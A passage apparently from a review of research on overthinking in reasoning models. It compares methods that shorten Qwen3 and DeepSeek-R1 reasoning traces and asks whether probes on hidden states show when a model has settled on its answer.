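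Checks help much more on hard problems. Tu and colleagues compared several ways of shortening Qwen3-4B-Thinking's traces. NoWait suppresses reflection words such as "wait" throughout. Another method inserts a sentence announcing the end of thinking, along with the closing marker, after the first step. DyCon, their own method, suppresses reflection words more strongly when the estimated remaining length is short. Each cell gives accuracy and average token count.

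| Benchmark | Full traces | NoWait | Closed after one step | DyCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.9% / 1,494 | 94.8% / 1,070 | 93.8% / 431 | 95.7% / 1,098 |
| MATH-500 | 96.2% / 6,749 | 92.6% / 5,062 | 91.8% / 1,975 | 96.2% / 6,092 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.3% / 21,493 | 53.3% / 12,393 | 63.3% / 10,817 | 86.7% / 18,867 |
| AIME 2025 | 76.7% / 22,708 | 53.3% / 13,322 | 50.0% / 13,506 | 76.7% / 21,100 |

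With reflection suppressed everywhere, the model solved 9 fewer of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and 7 fewer of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell by only about 1 point. Closing the trace after one step led to a similar loss on AIME, even though the model evidently went on reasoning in its answer, which still averaged more than 10,000 tokens. DyCon maintained accuracy but saved only 7 to 12 percent of the tokens on the AIME problems, compared with 27 percent on GSM8K. Much of the text on hard problems therefore seems to be useful.

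Models also differ in whether repeated checking helps them. On their date questions, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues tried a rule that stops reasoning after two consecutive verifications of the same answer. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 52.9 to 62.2 percent with half the words. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 83.8 to 68.9 percent, and recovered only to 80.2 percent when the rule required three verifications. A measure of overthinking that ignores the model will therefore be wrong for one of them.

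This explanation accounts for long traces on hard problems, but not for going through the same four options three times on a recall question. Even on recall questions, the highly confident traces make stopping look better than it is, because Boppana and colleagues selected them with hindsight. The selection excludes any trace that began at 90 percent and later dropped. One trace about a Python question also dropped after reaching 90 percent partway through. To decide whether stopping at 90 percent is safe, we need to know what share of all traces at that level later change their answer, and whether the change is for the better.

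### Whether the probe reads what the model cannot use

A probe learns from thousands of labeled examples, but the model never sees those labels. The hidden states may therefore contain the information in a form that only the trained probe can decode. If so, it is misleading to say that a model keeps reasoning although it "knows" the answer.

Forced answering is strong evidence against this for final answers on easy questions. DeepSeek-R1 could give its eventual answer early in its MMLU traces, without a probe or labels. At the beginning of the traces, when the two methods disagreed, forced answering was right more often than the probe. However, prompting for an answer triggers new computation, and a model that can recall a fact on request has not necessarily settled on it beforehand. The probe reads the hidden states before any such prompt, but it may do computation of its own. Since the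 two methods have different weaknesses and agree on MMLU, the simplest explanation is that the model commits to an answer early.

The evidence is weaker for smaller models. For the distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe did much better than forced answering throughout the trace. Boppana and colleagues suspect that small models answer poorly when their reasoning is cut off, but the same result would appear if the probe could extract an answer that the model could not yet state. The same two explanations could apply to the interruption test by Afzal and colleagues, in which a probe could predict success long before the model could state the answer.

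Correctness probes are the hardest case, because forced answering produces an answer but doesn't show whether it is correct. Such a probe may not even detect correctness. Tu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on the hidden states to mark every step after the first correct answer, and it labeled 92 to 95 percent of the steps correctly. But it often ended traces right after phrases such as "Final answer" or "In conclusion". It had learned to recognize the form of a conclusion, and it sometimes stopped at a wrong answer that the model would have later corrected.
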